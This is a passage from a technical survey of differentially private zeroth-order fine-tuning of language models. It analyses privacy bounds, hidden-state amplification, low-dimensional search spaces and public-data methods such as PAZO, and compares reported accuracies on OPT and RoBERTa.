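The limit is so low because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The solid ball hides only the length of u, and the squared length varies by a relative amount of only 2/d. For Gaussian directions, the squared length varies more, by √(2/d), or 0.0075% for 355 million parameters. Wang and Tang chose the ball because it leads to simpler formulas, but Gaussian directions should hide differences about 13,000 times larger, though still smaller than a 0.1% change.

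In the image experiment, the solid ball delayed the attack but did not prevent it. The relative error of the reconstructed images was 2.4% after 128 rounds and 0.6% after 1,024. The privacy theorem does not apply to this experiment, because changing a computer's image moves the minimum of its loss.

The proofs cover only exact slopes, but the implemented algorithm uses finite differences. The guarantee does not weaken with the number of rounds if neighbouring problems differ only in one computer's loss function in a single round. When training reuses a dataset, that loss function differs in every round, and the privacy losses accumulate as usual.

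Wang and Tang also criticise an earlier claim by Gratton and colleagues that privacy is possible without added noise. That claim treated the average of many random estimates as approximately normal. A good approximation requires many directions, but averaging over K directions divides the variance of the estimate by K, leaving less randomness to protect the data. The earlier guarantee also does not account for the remaining approximation error.

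### Hiding the intermediate models

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether random directions could strengthen the privacy of a method that does add noise. Chien, Chen and Li's *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2026) addresses this for training that releases only the final model. Ordinary composition assumes that an observer sees every intermediate model, so the privacy loss it calculates keeps growing with the number of steps. Hidden-state analysis can improve on this because noise from later steps also helps to hide earlier steps. This benefit is lost if the program publishes the compact record of seeds and noisy numbers, because that record would reveal every intermediate model.

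Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that the privacy loss of noisy gradient descent on smooth convex losses over a bounded region eventually stops growing. Such a result is possible because a gradient step with a suitable step size never moves two models further apart, and isotropic noise can hide a small difference between them in any direction.

Scalar noise lacks the second property. If two runs on neighbouring datasets have reached different models and then use the same random direction u, noise along u can hide only the part of the difference between the models that lies along u. In a large model, that part is almost none of the difference.

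Zeroth-order steps can also move two models further apart, even on a convex loss. For example, two models might differ by (1, 1), a distance of 1.41, on a quadratic loss with curvature 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. A gradient step of size 1 changes the difference to (0, 0.9), a distance of 0.9. A zeroth-order step of the same size that uses only the slope along the unit vector (1, −1)/√2 changes it to (0.55, 1.45), a distance of 1.55.

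### Mixed noise and perpendicular directions

Chien, Chen and Li changed the algorithm to deal with both problems. At each step, it draws K random unit vectors w₁, …, w_K that are perpendicular to one another. If D̄ₖ is the average clipped slope along wₖ, the new model is

Π[x − (α/K) Σₖ D̄ₖwₖ + (α/√K) Σₖ zₖwₖ + (α/√d) z′]

where Π moves the result to the nearest point in a ball of radius R. The scalar noises zₖ have variance βσ², and the isotropic noise z′ has variance (1 − β)σ² in each coordinate. The expected squared lengths of the scalar and isotropic noise in the update are βα²σ² and (1 − β)α²σ², so the total is α²σ² for any β and K. Setting K = 1 and β = 1 gives pure scalar noise, as in DPZero, while β = 0 gives pure isotropic noise.

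The perpendicular directions make it unlikely that a step moves two models far apart. In the two-dimensional example, the distance grew because the difference between the models had no component along the chosen direction, while the difference between their gradients had a large one. The span of K random perpendicular directions contains, on average, a fraction K/d of any fixed vector's squared length, and this fraction varies less as K grows. For a strongly convex loss, a step with enough directions almost never increases the distance.

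The first-order proof needs the distance to shrink or stay the same in every case, so it does not apply even if the distance almost never grows. Chien, Chen and Li therefore compare run A, on one dataset, with run B, on its neighbour, through a third, imaginary run. Runs A and B use the same directions and noise.

1. Until some late step τ, it is identical to run B.
2. From then on, it uses run A's dataset, and a small push at each step moves it towards run A.
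3. By the final step it has met run A, except with a small probability that some step moved the models too far apart.

The third run and run A therefore end with the same model, except with that failure probability, which becomes part of δ. The third run differs from run B only in the steps after τ. Switching the dataset changes only the K slopes, and the scalar noise hides this change. The pushes can point in any direction, so hiding them requires isotropic noise.

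Only the steps after τ contribute to the privacy loss, so training for longer before τ does not increase it. All models stay in a ball of radius R, so the pushes never have to cover a distance greater than 2R. With more steps after τ, each push can be shorter and the pushes add less privacy loss in total, but the differing example contributes to the loss more often. The best τ balances these two effects.

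### The bound for strongly convex losses

The balance leads to an explicit bound when each example's loss is ℓ-smooth and μ-strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least μ in every direction. The slopes are along unit vectors, so the clipping threshold C is √d times smaller than the equivalent threshold for directions of length √d. If each loss is also C-Lipschitz and the step size is α = K/ℓ, Chien, Chen and Li prove (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε of order

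√( (C² log(1/δ)/(n²σ²)) · min(T, ℓRn√d/(KC)) )

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters and T the number of steps. The paper writes M for ℓ and Δ for C. The bound grows as it would under ordinary composition until T is about ℓRn√d/(KC), then stays constant.

The bound requires a minimum number of directions,

K ≥ (20/3) · ((1 + c²)/(1 − c²))² · ln((4/δ) · ℓRn√(2d)/C)

where c = 1 − μ/ℓ. For a condition number ℓ/μ of 10, with n = 1,000, 355 million parameters, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ℓR/C = 1, this comes to about 18,000 directions per step, compared with one for DPZero. (A slightly weaker version of the condition in the proof gives about 12,400.) A condition number of 100 would require about 2 million directions, while the paper's plots for strongly convex losses use a condition number of about 1.1, for which roughly 210 would be enough.

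With 18,000 directions per step, each example needs 36,000 forward passes per step. The bound stops growing after about 1,000 steps, by which time the algorithm has evaluated about 19 million directions on every example. A larger K reduces the number of steps but not this total. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 directions in a whole run of DPZero, so training at that scale would end long before hidden-state analysis improved on ordinary composition.

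Storing 18,000 perpendicular vectors for a model of this size would take about 26 terabytes at four bytes per number. Regenerating the directions from seeds, as MeZO does, would normally give independent vectors that are not exactly perpendicular. With 18,000 directions and the other constants near 1, the proof also requires each perturbation to have a total length below about 4 × 10⁻¹², while the length in ordinary experiments is about 19.

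Strong convexity also conflicts with the low effective rank that DPZero's error bound depends on. A loss with curvature of at least μ in all d directions has an effective rank of at least dμ/ℓ. For 355 million parameters and a condition number of 10, the effective rank is at least 35.5 million. The theorem requires K to be at most d/2, which limits the condition number to about 940 in this example, so the effective rank must be at least about 380,000.

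### Whether more directions improve privacy

Once the bound has stopped growing, ε falls in proportion to 1/√K for a fixed σ. Chien, Chen and Li present this as a privacy advantage of using more directions that ordinary composition does not reveal. But the step size K/ℓ also grows with K, and the noise term in their error bound is proportional to ασ². For a given ε, the privacy bound determines ασ², and therefore the size of the noise term, independently of K. More directions reduce the number of steps, but this error bound does not show that they reduce the harm from privacy noise.

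Chien, Chen and Li describe their result as a positive answer to Gupta and colleagues' question. It is positive in a limited sense, because the added noise hides the data while the random directions mainly keep the two runs from moving apart. In the paper's rough comparison, the zeroth-order bound at best matches Altschuler and Talwar's bound for gradient descent, and only when K = d, so the comparison does not show that random directions give better privacy than exact gradients.

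Perpendicular directions may also have less of an advantage over independent ones than the bounds imply. Chien, Chen and Li obtain a much weaker bound for independent directions and believe that these cannot bring two models closer together. But independent random directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular, so when K is far below d they should behave almost like exactly perpendicular ones. Much of the difference between the bounds may therefore come from the method of proof.

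### Non-convex losses

The general theorem also covers nonconvex losses, but it still requires smooth, Lipschitz losses and a bounded region. It has no simple formula for ε, so a program has to search over τ, the sizes of the pushes and the division between scalar and isotropic noise. The search does not have to find the best choice, because any choice that satisfies the theorem's conditions gives a valid guarantee. Another version covers random batches and includes amplification by subsampling.

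When the loss is non-convex, even an exact gradient step can move two models apart, and with the step size K/ℓ it can double the distance between them. A zeroth-order step changes the models in only K of the d dimensions, so the distance grows much more slowly. With 200 directions and the other settings from the strongly convex example, it could grow by about a third during the steps that affect the privacy bound. The 18,000 directions are needed to ensure that distances almost never grow, but the general theorem can work with fewer.

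This favourable result depends on the region's size. If ℓR/C were 10 instead of 1, the pushes would need ten times as many steps and the distance could grow about twentyfold. A shorter period after τ would limit the growth but require larger pushes, and therefore more noise for the same ε. Chien, Chen and Li plot bounds that level off for non-convex losses with 1,000 and 2,000 examples, but they do not yet consider the method ready for fine-tuning language models.

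## Searching fewer parameters or better directions

DPZero and most of its relatives draw random directions from all d dimensions. If most of the gradient lies in a known space of k dimensions, a method can search only that space, so that it depends on k instead of d. This introduces an error from the part of the gradient outside the space.

### What a smaller space changes

Let G be a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and let u be uniform on the sphere of radius √k in k dimensions. The method perturbs the parameters along Gu instead of u. As λ goes to 0, the average estimate is

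E[(∇f·Gu) Gu] = GGᵀ∇f

which is the projection of the gradient onto the space. The estimate's expected squared length falls from d‖∇f‖² to k‖GGᵀ∇f‖², and the privacy noise zGu has a typical length of σ√k instead of σ√d. Averaging more directions cannot recover the part of the gradient outside the space. If the space never changes, training can stop at a point where the whole remaining gradient lies outside it.

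In the earlier three-dimensional example, the gradient was (2, 1, 2) and the estimates had an average squared length of 27. Suppose that a similar dataset has the gradient (2, 2, 1), and that the method searches only along the direction of this second gradient. With k = 1, u is either 1 or −1, and both values give the same estimate of the original gradient, about (1.78, 1.78, 0.89). The estimate therefore has no random scatter, and it keeps 79% of the original gradient's squared length.

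Searching a k-dimensional subspace chosen at random does not reduce the dependence on d. Such a subspace contains, on average, k/d of the gradient's squared length. The best guaranteed decrease in the loss per step, ‖GGᵀ∇F‖²/(2ℓk), therefore averages ‖∇F‖²/(2ℓd), the same as for random directions in all d dimensions. A random subspace does not reduce the effect of privacy noise either, even if the clipping threshold is lowered in proportion to the smaller slopes. A smaller space helps only if it contains more than k/d of the gradient's squared length.

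Low effective rank further limits the benefit of restricting the search to k dimensions. The noise raises the loss in proportion to Tr(GᵀHG), which is at most ℓ times the smaller of k and r, so the restriction improves this bound only when k is less than r.

### Spaces chosen without looking at the data

LoRA fixes the search space before training. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 16,384 parameters instead of about a million. B usually starts at zero, so the first updates can change the sum W + BA only through the random rows of A. LoRA therefore begins by searching a random subspace, which may explain why Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO needed about as many steps with LoRA as with all the parameters.

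Non-private methods have gone further. SubZero, the basis of *SubZero+* (2026), perturbs each weight matrix by UZVᵀ, where U and V are random matrices with r perpendicular columns each and Z is an r × r matrix of normally distributed entries. With r = 8, a perturbation of a million weights has only 64 degrees of freedom. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports that search directions remain noisy and inefficient even in such subspaces, so its method learns the subspace from loss differences. *AIM-ZO* (2026) builds the subspace from forward-pass activations.

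A private method could learn a space from its earlier noisy loss differences without further privacy loss, because that is post-processing. Using activations to learn the space would require extra noise, because they come directly from the private examples.

### Pruning by the weights alone

Liu and colleagues proposed DP-ZOSO, which trains in stages, and DP-ZOPO, which also restricts training to a few per cent of the parameters. At each new stage, DP-ZOSO doubles the number of steps, halves the step size and increases λ. It also penalises the squared distance from the previous stage's final model. This penalty makes a mildly non-convex loss convex within each stage, and its gradient needs no noise because the penalty does not involve the data.

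The schedule has little effect by itself. On the SST-2 sentiment task, raising λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ during training gave a final loss of 0.3137, compared with 0.3153 for the best fixed value. In 15 comparisons on RoBERTa-large, covering five tasks at three privacy levels, DP-ZOSO tied with DPZero once and did worse 14 times.

DP-ZOPO's improvement therefore comes from pruning, which here means freezing most parameters, not deleting them. It chooses the parameters to train as follows.

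1. Replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the layers' weight matrices together and add up all the entries of the product.
2. Estimate the derivative of this sum with respect to each weight, using random directions.
3. Multiply each derivative by its weight to obtain a score, which is meant to be high for weights on strong paths through the network.
4. Draw perturbations only for the parameters with the best scores.

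No step uses a private example, so the selection costs no privacy, even when DP-ZOPO recalculates the scores at a later stage.

Liu and colleagues bound the number of loss evaluations needed to come within η of the minimum loss. With one direction per step and batches of B examples, it is of order

(v² + dC² + dλ²L⁴ + dC²B log(1/δ)/(n²ε²)) / (μη)

where v² limits the variance of the gradients between examples, λ has its final value, and μ comes from a condition similar to the PL condition. For DP-ZOPO, the number of trained parameters in the last stage replaces d. Training 1% of the parameters thus divides three of the four terms by 100.

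The bound does not guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The theorem's step size depends on the total number of steps, which also depends on the step size, and both conditions can hold only if η is at least of order dC² log(1/δ)/(μn²ε²). This limit has the same form as DPZero's bound under the PL condition, with d in place of r. The bound also doesn't account for any increase in loss from freezing the other parameters, so it is useful only if training the remaining ones is enough to reach a low loss.

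On RoBERTa-large at ε = 4, DP-ZOPO reached 74.9% on MNLI and 92.0% on TREC, compared with 69.4% and 87.6% for DPZero. These headline figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the results for the five tasks come from four variants of it. The most consistent variant, which keeps the parameters from earlier stages and adds new ones, beat DPZero on all five tasks at ε = 4, by between 0.2 points on SNLI and 4.5 on MNLI. Each result is from one random seed and 1,000 test examples.

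The gains do not seem to come mainly from reduced noise. On SNLI, pruning improved accuracy by 2.7 points at ε = 2, but by 4 to 5 points both at ε = 8 and without noise. The best share of parameters to train was also larger under stronger privacy, about 4% at ε = 2, whereas the theory suggests training fewer parameters when noise is high.

The scores may not identify important parameters very well either. When DP-ZOPO chose 0.5% of the parameters afresh at each stage, only 0.54% of the first selection reappeared in the second, compared with 0.5% expected from random selection. When it chose 4%, the overlap was 9.0%, compared with 4% expected from random selection. The random-direction estimate in step 2 is a more likely cause than the privacy noise Liu and colleagues blame, because the scores depend only on the weights, which usually change little during fine-tuning. With 355 million parameters,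 even an estimate from 1,000 directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.002 with the true derivative.

### Spending privacy on the choice

A method can also use private data to choose the space, if it counts the choice against the privacy budget. To fine-tune image generators, *DP-SAPF* (2026) averages the clipped gradients for each candidate weight matrix over the sensitive images, adds noise, and trains the matrices whose noisy gradients have the largest norms. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a space from gradients during fine-tuning and adds noise only within it. Both methods use backpropagation, so they lose the memory savings of a zeroth-order method.

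*DP-SelFT* (2026) describes selective fine-tuning as largely unexplored under differential privacy, and the usual selection criteria as mismatched with the aims of private training. The same mismatch could also apply to DP-ZOPO, whose scores do not account for how much noise each parameter will receive.

### Three ways to use public gradients

Public data make it possible to choose directions that fit the task without using any of the privacy budget. Gong and Li's three PAZO methods compute gradients on a small public dataset by backpropagation, without noise, and use the private data only through noisy loss values.

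**PAZO-M mixes the two kinds of gradient.** If h is the gradient of a public batch and D̄ the average clipped directional difference of a private batch, the new model is

x − α[a·h + (1 − a)(D̄ + z)u]

The mixing weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the noise z affects only the private part. PAZO-M can average several directions, but this adds correspondingly more noise to each number.

**PAZO-P searches within the span of public gradients.** At each step, it computes the gradients of k public batches and turns them into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of G. The new model is

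x − α(D̄ + z)Gu

where D̄ now measures slopes along Gu. The private losses determine how to combine the public gradients, and both the estimate and the noise stay inside their span. The experiments used k between 3 and 10. A version that skips making the vectors perpendicular takes larger steps where the public gradients agree, and its accuracy was usually similar.

**PAZO-S picks one public gradient.** It computes k public gradients h₁, …, h_k and estimates the private loss at each candidate model x − αhⱼ by clipping each example's loss at C, averaging, and adding noise. It then adds a small random vector to the gradient whose candidate has the lowest noisy loss, scores this extra candidate in the same way, and moves to the best of the k + 1. As with several directions per step, releasing k + 1 noisy losses multiplies the noise variance on each by k + 1.

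PAZO-S clips each example's loss rather than a difference between losses, so C must be large enough for a whole loss, even though the candidates' losses may differ only slightly. Clipping each example's change in loss from the current model would probably allow a much smaller C, but would require one more forward pass.

### The error that private data cannot remove

The bounds for PAZO assume that the losses are smooth and L-Lipschitz, and that the gradients on the full public and private datasets differ by at most γ in norm throughout training. Let s² be the variance of the gradient of one public example and B′ the size of a public batch. The table gives the main terms in the bounds on the squared gradient norm, without constants and logarithms.

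| Method | Shrinks with more private data | Remains |
|---|---|---|
| PAZO-M | ((1 − a)/a) · √d/(nε) | γ² + (a/(1 − a))² s²/B′ |
| PAZO-P | k/(nε) | L√(γ² + s²/B′) |
| PAZO-S | no such term | L(γ + s/√B′) + γ² + s²/B′ |

The bounds for PAZO-M and PAZO-P also contain a variance term that shrinks with the size of the private batch. Gong and Li correctly describe the rates of PAZO-P and PAZO-S as independent of d, but the mismatch terms, which contain γ, remain however many private examples are available. An additional limit on the loss improves the dependence on dimension to d^(1/4) for PAZO-M and √k log k for PAZO-P, but doesn't remove the mismatch terms.

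In PAZO-M, the exact weight on γ² is proportional to a√d/(2(1 − a) + a√d), which goes to zero as the mixing weight a does. But for a model with 125 million parameters and a = 0.25, the lowest value tested, this fraction is 0.9995. Halving the fraction would require a ≈ 0.0002, and the privacy term would then grow from order √d to order d.

The bound for PAZO-P can be improved. The proof counts L times the length of the part of the gradient outside the span of the k public gradients as error at each step. But this part is perpendicular to the span, so it reduces progress by only its squared length. The average of the public gradients lies in the span, so this squared length is at most γ² + s²/(kB′) on average. The remaining error is therefore of order γ² + s²/(kB′) instead of L√(γ² + s²/B′). The improved bound falls as k grows, which is a reason to use several public gradients. The original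 proof gives no such reason because it compares the private gradient with only one public gradient.

PAZO-S has the weakest guarantee. Its bound contains neither n nor ε. The proof doesn't use the fact that the chosen candidate had a low private loss, so the same guarantee would hold for a method that ignored the private data and picked a public gradient at random.

### Results on images and text

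Gong and Li tested PAZO on two image tasks and two text tasks:

- **CIFAR-10**, images from ten classes. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and treated 4% of the training images, with slightly unequal class sizes, as public.
- **Tiny-ImageNet**, small images from 200 classes. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, with 20 public images per class from the same dataset.
- **IMDB**, film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They trained a recurrent network from scratch, with 2,000 Amazon product reviews as public data.
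- **MNLI**, with 512 private examples per class. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts, using 100 public examples per class from SNLI.

The first-order baselines that used public data were DPMD, DOPE-SGD and GEP. Each row of the table gives test accuracy in per cent for the best of these three and the best PAZO method.

| Task | ε | DPZero | DP-SGD | First-order with public data | PAZO | Public data only |
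|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 47.0 | 46.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 | 66.1 |
| | 1 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 | |
| | 3 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 72.9 | 70.5 | |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| | 1 | 27.5 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 31.0 | |
| | 2 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 31.2 | |
| IMDB | 0.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 68.4 |
| | 1 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 75.0 | 74.5 | |
| | 3 | 63.8 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 74.2 | |
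| MNLI | 0.1 | failed | 52.6 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 60.8 |
| | 1 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 | |
| | 3 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | |

DPZero does poorly outside prompt-based fine-tuning, and privacy noise is not the main cause. Without any noise, zeroth-order training reached 49.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary SGD reached 86.3%. The gap was also large on Tiny-ImageNet (28.6% versus 52.9%) and IMDB (63.8% versus 89.5%). It was smaller on MNLI (68.4% versus 78.9%), which uses prompts and a pretrained language model. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, training on the small public dataset alone beat DPZero at every privacy level.

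Averaging five directions per step instead of one improved DPZero by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on MNLI. Tang and colleagues had seen no such gain, but in this comparison both versions trained for the same number of epochs, so the five-direction version used five times as many loss evaluations. PAZO gained at most 2.3 points from the extra directions.

PAZO beats the first-order methods on all four tasks at ε = 0.1, though by only 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. At ε = 2 or 3, the best first-order method beats PAZO on all four tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 2, plain DP-SGD beats every method that uses public data. All results come from one random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

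Gong and Li present PAZO's steady accuracy across privacy levels as robustness. This steadiness also means that PAZO gains almost nothing from a looser privacy budget, as expected if mismatch rather than privacy noise limits its accuracy.

The steadiness also makes it unclear how much PAZO learns from the private data. On CIFAR-10, it beats public-only training by 4.8 points at ε = 0.1 and 4.4 points at ε = 3, although the noise is far larger at ε = 0.1. If the gain came from the private losses, it should shrink as the noise grows. Some of the gain may instead come from the random perturbations, which could reduce overfitting to the few public examples. Running PAZO with random numbers in place of the private losses would test this. MNLI gives clearer evidence that private data help, as PAZO-P improves from 63.5% at ε = 0.1 to 70.3% at ε = 3.

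### The speedup

The reported speedup of up to 16 times per iteration compares the fastest PAZO method with the slowest baseline. On CIFAR-10, PAZO-M took 0.051 seconds per iteration and GEP took 0.830. DP-SGD took 0.420 seconds, about eight times as long as PAZO-M. The same comparison gives a factor of about five on Tiny-ImageNet, nine on IMDB and two on MNLI. PAZO and the first-order methods trained for 100 epochs with the same private batch size, so PAZO should also be faster over whole runs.

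PAZO is faster because it computes no gradients for individual private examples. But it runs backpropagation on the public batches, so it needs more memory than DPZero and cannot train a model when only its losses are available. PAZO-M and PAZO-S store one public gradient of d numbers, and PAZO-P stores k such gradients.

### Private scores for prompts

PAZO-S generates candidates without private data and uses noisy private scores to choose among them. *DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to prompts. Its evolution strategy uses a language model to rewrite the current best prompts, scores six candidates per round on private examples, and keeps the best two. Rewriting adds no privacy loss, so the total loss depends only on the 18 scores released in three rounds. At ε ≤ 0.71, the resulting prompts averaged 88.1% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 49.5% for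 an earlier private method that builds prompts word by word and 95.0% for a non-private method.

The private scores can't have contributed much to this result. Each score is a prompt's accuracy on ten examples, which lies between 0 and 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. If one prompt is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the noisy scores rank them correctly only about 53% of the time. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the language model's skill at writing prompts.

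### When suitable public data exist

PAZO depends heavily on how closely the public data resemble the private data. Gong and Li varied this at ε = 1:

| Private data | Public data | PAZO-M | PAZO-P | PAZO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | slightly unequal classes | 71.3 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | very unequal classes | 66.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 67.8 | 69.8 | 68.9 |

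Replacing SNLI with public examples from MNLI itself improved PAZO-M by 7.9 points, whereas loosening ε from 0.1 to 3 had improved it by only 0.4. Its measured γ was 39 with MNLI and 71 with SNLI. At γ = 71, the bound for PAZO-M could guarantee only that the typical gradient length falls to about 100.

The two image tasks are favourable because their public images come from the same dataset as the private ones. Using Amazon reviews as public data for IMDB, and SNLI for MNLI, is more realistic, since someone with private reviews or sentence pairs could obtain them. Hospital records or internal company documents may have no close public equivalent. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Private Evolution, which creates synthetic text by generating candidates with a public model and selecting among them privately. When the initial candidates do not match the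 private data, the method converges poorly and produces less useful text.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a public dataset is close enough. Calculating γ requires the gradient on the private data, so a private estimate would need noise in all d coordinates. Comparing the accuracy of models trained with different public datasets is easier, but this also uses private data and should count against the privacy budget.

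## Accuracy, memory and running time measured on language models

Without suitable public data, a private zeroth-order method has to search along random directions, and the theory predicts that this is a modest disadvantage only if the loss has low effective rank. Experiments that fine-tune language models of different sizes give indirect evidence of whether this condition holds. Most of them date from 2023 to 2025 and use RoBERTa (2019) and the OPT family (2022), which are weak models by current standards. Most also train on only 1,000 to 1,500 examples.

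### Model size and the cost of privacy

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned six OPT models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of SQuAD, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The private F1 scores are averages over five runs. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of fine-tuning's improvement that remains when training is private.

| Model | No fine-tuning | DP-ZO, ε = 1 | Non-private | Gap | Share of improvement kept |
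|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 27.2 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 89% |
| OPT-2.7B | 29.9 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 3.8 | 93% |
| OPT-6.7B | 36.5 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 5.1 | 90% |
| OPT-13B | 46.2 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 4.6 | 89% |
| OPT-30B | 46.5 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 4.5 | 89% |
| OPT-66B | 48.1 | 84.1 | 87.5 | 3.4 | 91% |

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, private fine-tuning keeps about 90% of the improvement from non-private fine-tuning at every model size, so the proportional loss from privacy seems roughly constant. They conclude that larger models lose less, because the gap between private and non-private scores falls from 5.7 points to 3.4 as models grow. But larger models also start from a higher score, so fine-tuning has less to add. The fall is also uneven, since the 2.7-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the models with 6.7, 13 and 30 billion, and private scores vary by about a point between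 runs.

Even a constant loss of accuracy from privacy is better than the worst-case theory predicts, but the experiment is a weaker test of dependence on dimension than the model sizes suggest. LoRA's thin matrices grow with the width of a layer rather than its square, so the number of trained parameters, d, rises only about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest. An error proportional to √d would grow about 3.5-fold.

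Full fine-tuning is a harder test of whether DP-ZO's accuracy depends on dimension. On OPT-13B at ε = 1, DP-ZO scored 82.2 when it trained all 13 billion parameters and 82.3 with LoRA, which trains less than 1% as many. An error proportional to √d would be at least ten times larger for full fine-tuning. LoRA ran for 75,000 steps and full fine-tuning for only 10,000. But in a separate comparison of step counts, LoRA scored 81.4 after 10,000 steps, so matching the lengths would probably not put LoRA ahead. On the three smaller models, LoRA led by 2.3 to 3.1 points, and its extra steps may account for some of that lead.

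Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the gap to non-private training grows with model size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models with DPZero on 1,000 examples at ε = 2, with three random seeds. On SST-2, the gap was 1.4 points for the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and 2.4 points for the one with 6.7 billion. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 1.6 to 3.7 points. Standard errors of up to 2.3 points make these increases uncertain. At ε = 6, no gap on either task exceeded 0.8 points. Bao and colleagues, who mostly used one seed, found that at ε = 2 the gap shrank between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, from 4.5 to 1.1 points on SST-2 and from 5.8 to 5.0 on SQuAD.

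These results are strong evidence against an error that grows as √d in practice. They are weaker evidence for low effective rank, because several other things change with model size. DPZero's error bound depends on the starting loss as well as on r, and a better pretrained model starts closer to a good solution. Pretraining quality can matter more than size. At ε = 1, Tang and colleagues' method scored 89.8 on SQuAD with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, compared with 81.3 for OPT-6.7B and 82.3 for OPT-13B. Mistral-7B already scored 68.4 without fine-tuning.

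Prompts also help at every size. Malladi and colleagues found that zeroth-order training does much worse without them, and Gong and Li found that it does much worse without a pretrained language model. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on one model avoids most of these problems, because the pretrained model and the prompts stay the same, but it still changes the loss surface along with d.

### Accuracy compared with first-order training

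Zhang and colleagues compared DPZero with DP-AdamW on RoBERTa-large, using 512 examples per class and three random seeds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ε = 2 for the private methods. The non-private versions of DPZero and DP-AdamW are MeZO and AdamW, respectively.

| Task | No fine-tuning | AdamW | DP-AdamW | MeZO | DPZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
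| SST-5 | 35.5 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| SNLI | 50.2 | 86.4 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 73.6 |
| MNLI | 48.8 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| RTE | 51.4 | 83.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| TREC | 32.0 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 82.0 |

DPZero is slightly more accurate than DP-AdamW on SST-2, within a point of it on SST-5 and SNLI, and 7.6 points behind on MNLI. Its average accuracy over the six tasks is 71.3%, compared with 73.5% for DP-AdamW and 71.7% for DP-LoRA, the private first-order method that trains only LoRA's matrices. The lead on SST-2 depends on which implementation of DP-AdamW is used, since another one reached 92.3%. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned only the clipping threshold for DPZero, but both the threshold and the step size for the first-order methods.

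On average, DPZero scores 11.6 points below non-private AdamW. MeZO, which is zeroth-order but not private, scores 7.1 points below AdamW, so 7.1 points of the gap can be attributed to zeroth-order training and the other 4.5 to privacy. Privacy lowers the score of first-order training by 9.4 points, so by this calculation it harms zeroth-order training about half as much.

This division depends on how long MeZO trains. MeZO averaged 75.8% on the six tasks after 10,000 steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and 80.5% when Bao and colleagues trained it to convergence.

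| Non-private zeroth-order baseline | Loss from zeroth-order training | Remaining loss to DPZero |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO, 10,000 steps | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| MeZO, trained to convergence | 2.3 | 9.2 |

With the longer baseline, zeroth-order training alone reduces accuracy only slightly, and the remaining loss is about as large as the loss from privacy in first-order training. On MNLI, the loss from zeroth-order training falls from 12.2 points to 1.6, while the remaining loss rises from 6.5 to 17.1. The remaining loss includes the effect of stopping DPZero after 10,000 steps, which is also partly due to privacy, because a longer run needs more noise at each step. Some of the loss is avoidable, since DP-AggZO did much better on MNLI at the same ε.

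Relaxing the privacy requirement helps first-order training more than zeroth-order training. At ε = 6, DP-AdamW averages 77.6% and DPZero 74.4%, so the difference grows from 2.2 points to 3.2. DPZero is only 1.4 points below MeZO's score after the same number of steps, so a larger ε could hardly improve it without longer training.

On OPT models, whether DP-ZO or DP-SGD scores higher depends on which parameters they train. With LoRA at ε = 1, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other on SQuAD for OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B, and DP-ZO led by 0.9 and 1.8 points on the two model sizes in between. With full fine-tuning, DP-SGD led by 2.7 points on OPT-1.3B and 2.6 on OPT-2.7B. Tang and colleagues give no first-order results for full fine-tuning of larger models, because their straightforward implementation ran out of memory on one 80-gigabyte processor.

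### Results with more training data

More data reduce the noise needed for a given ε, and private accuracy improves accordingly. Tang and colleagues varied the number of SQuAD examples for OPT-13B with LoRA, keeping ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Examples | DP-ZO | Non-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 74.9 | 86.4 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 78.3 | 86.5 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 2.6 |

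With twenty times as much data, private training gained 9.4 points, while non-private training gained only half a point. This suggests that noise was the main limit on DP-ZO with small datasets.

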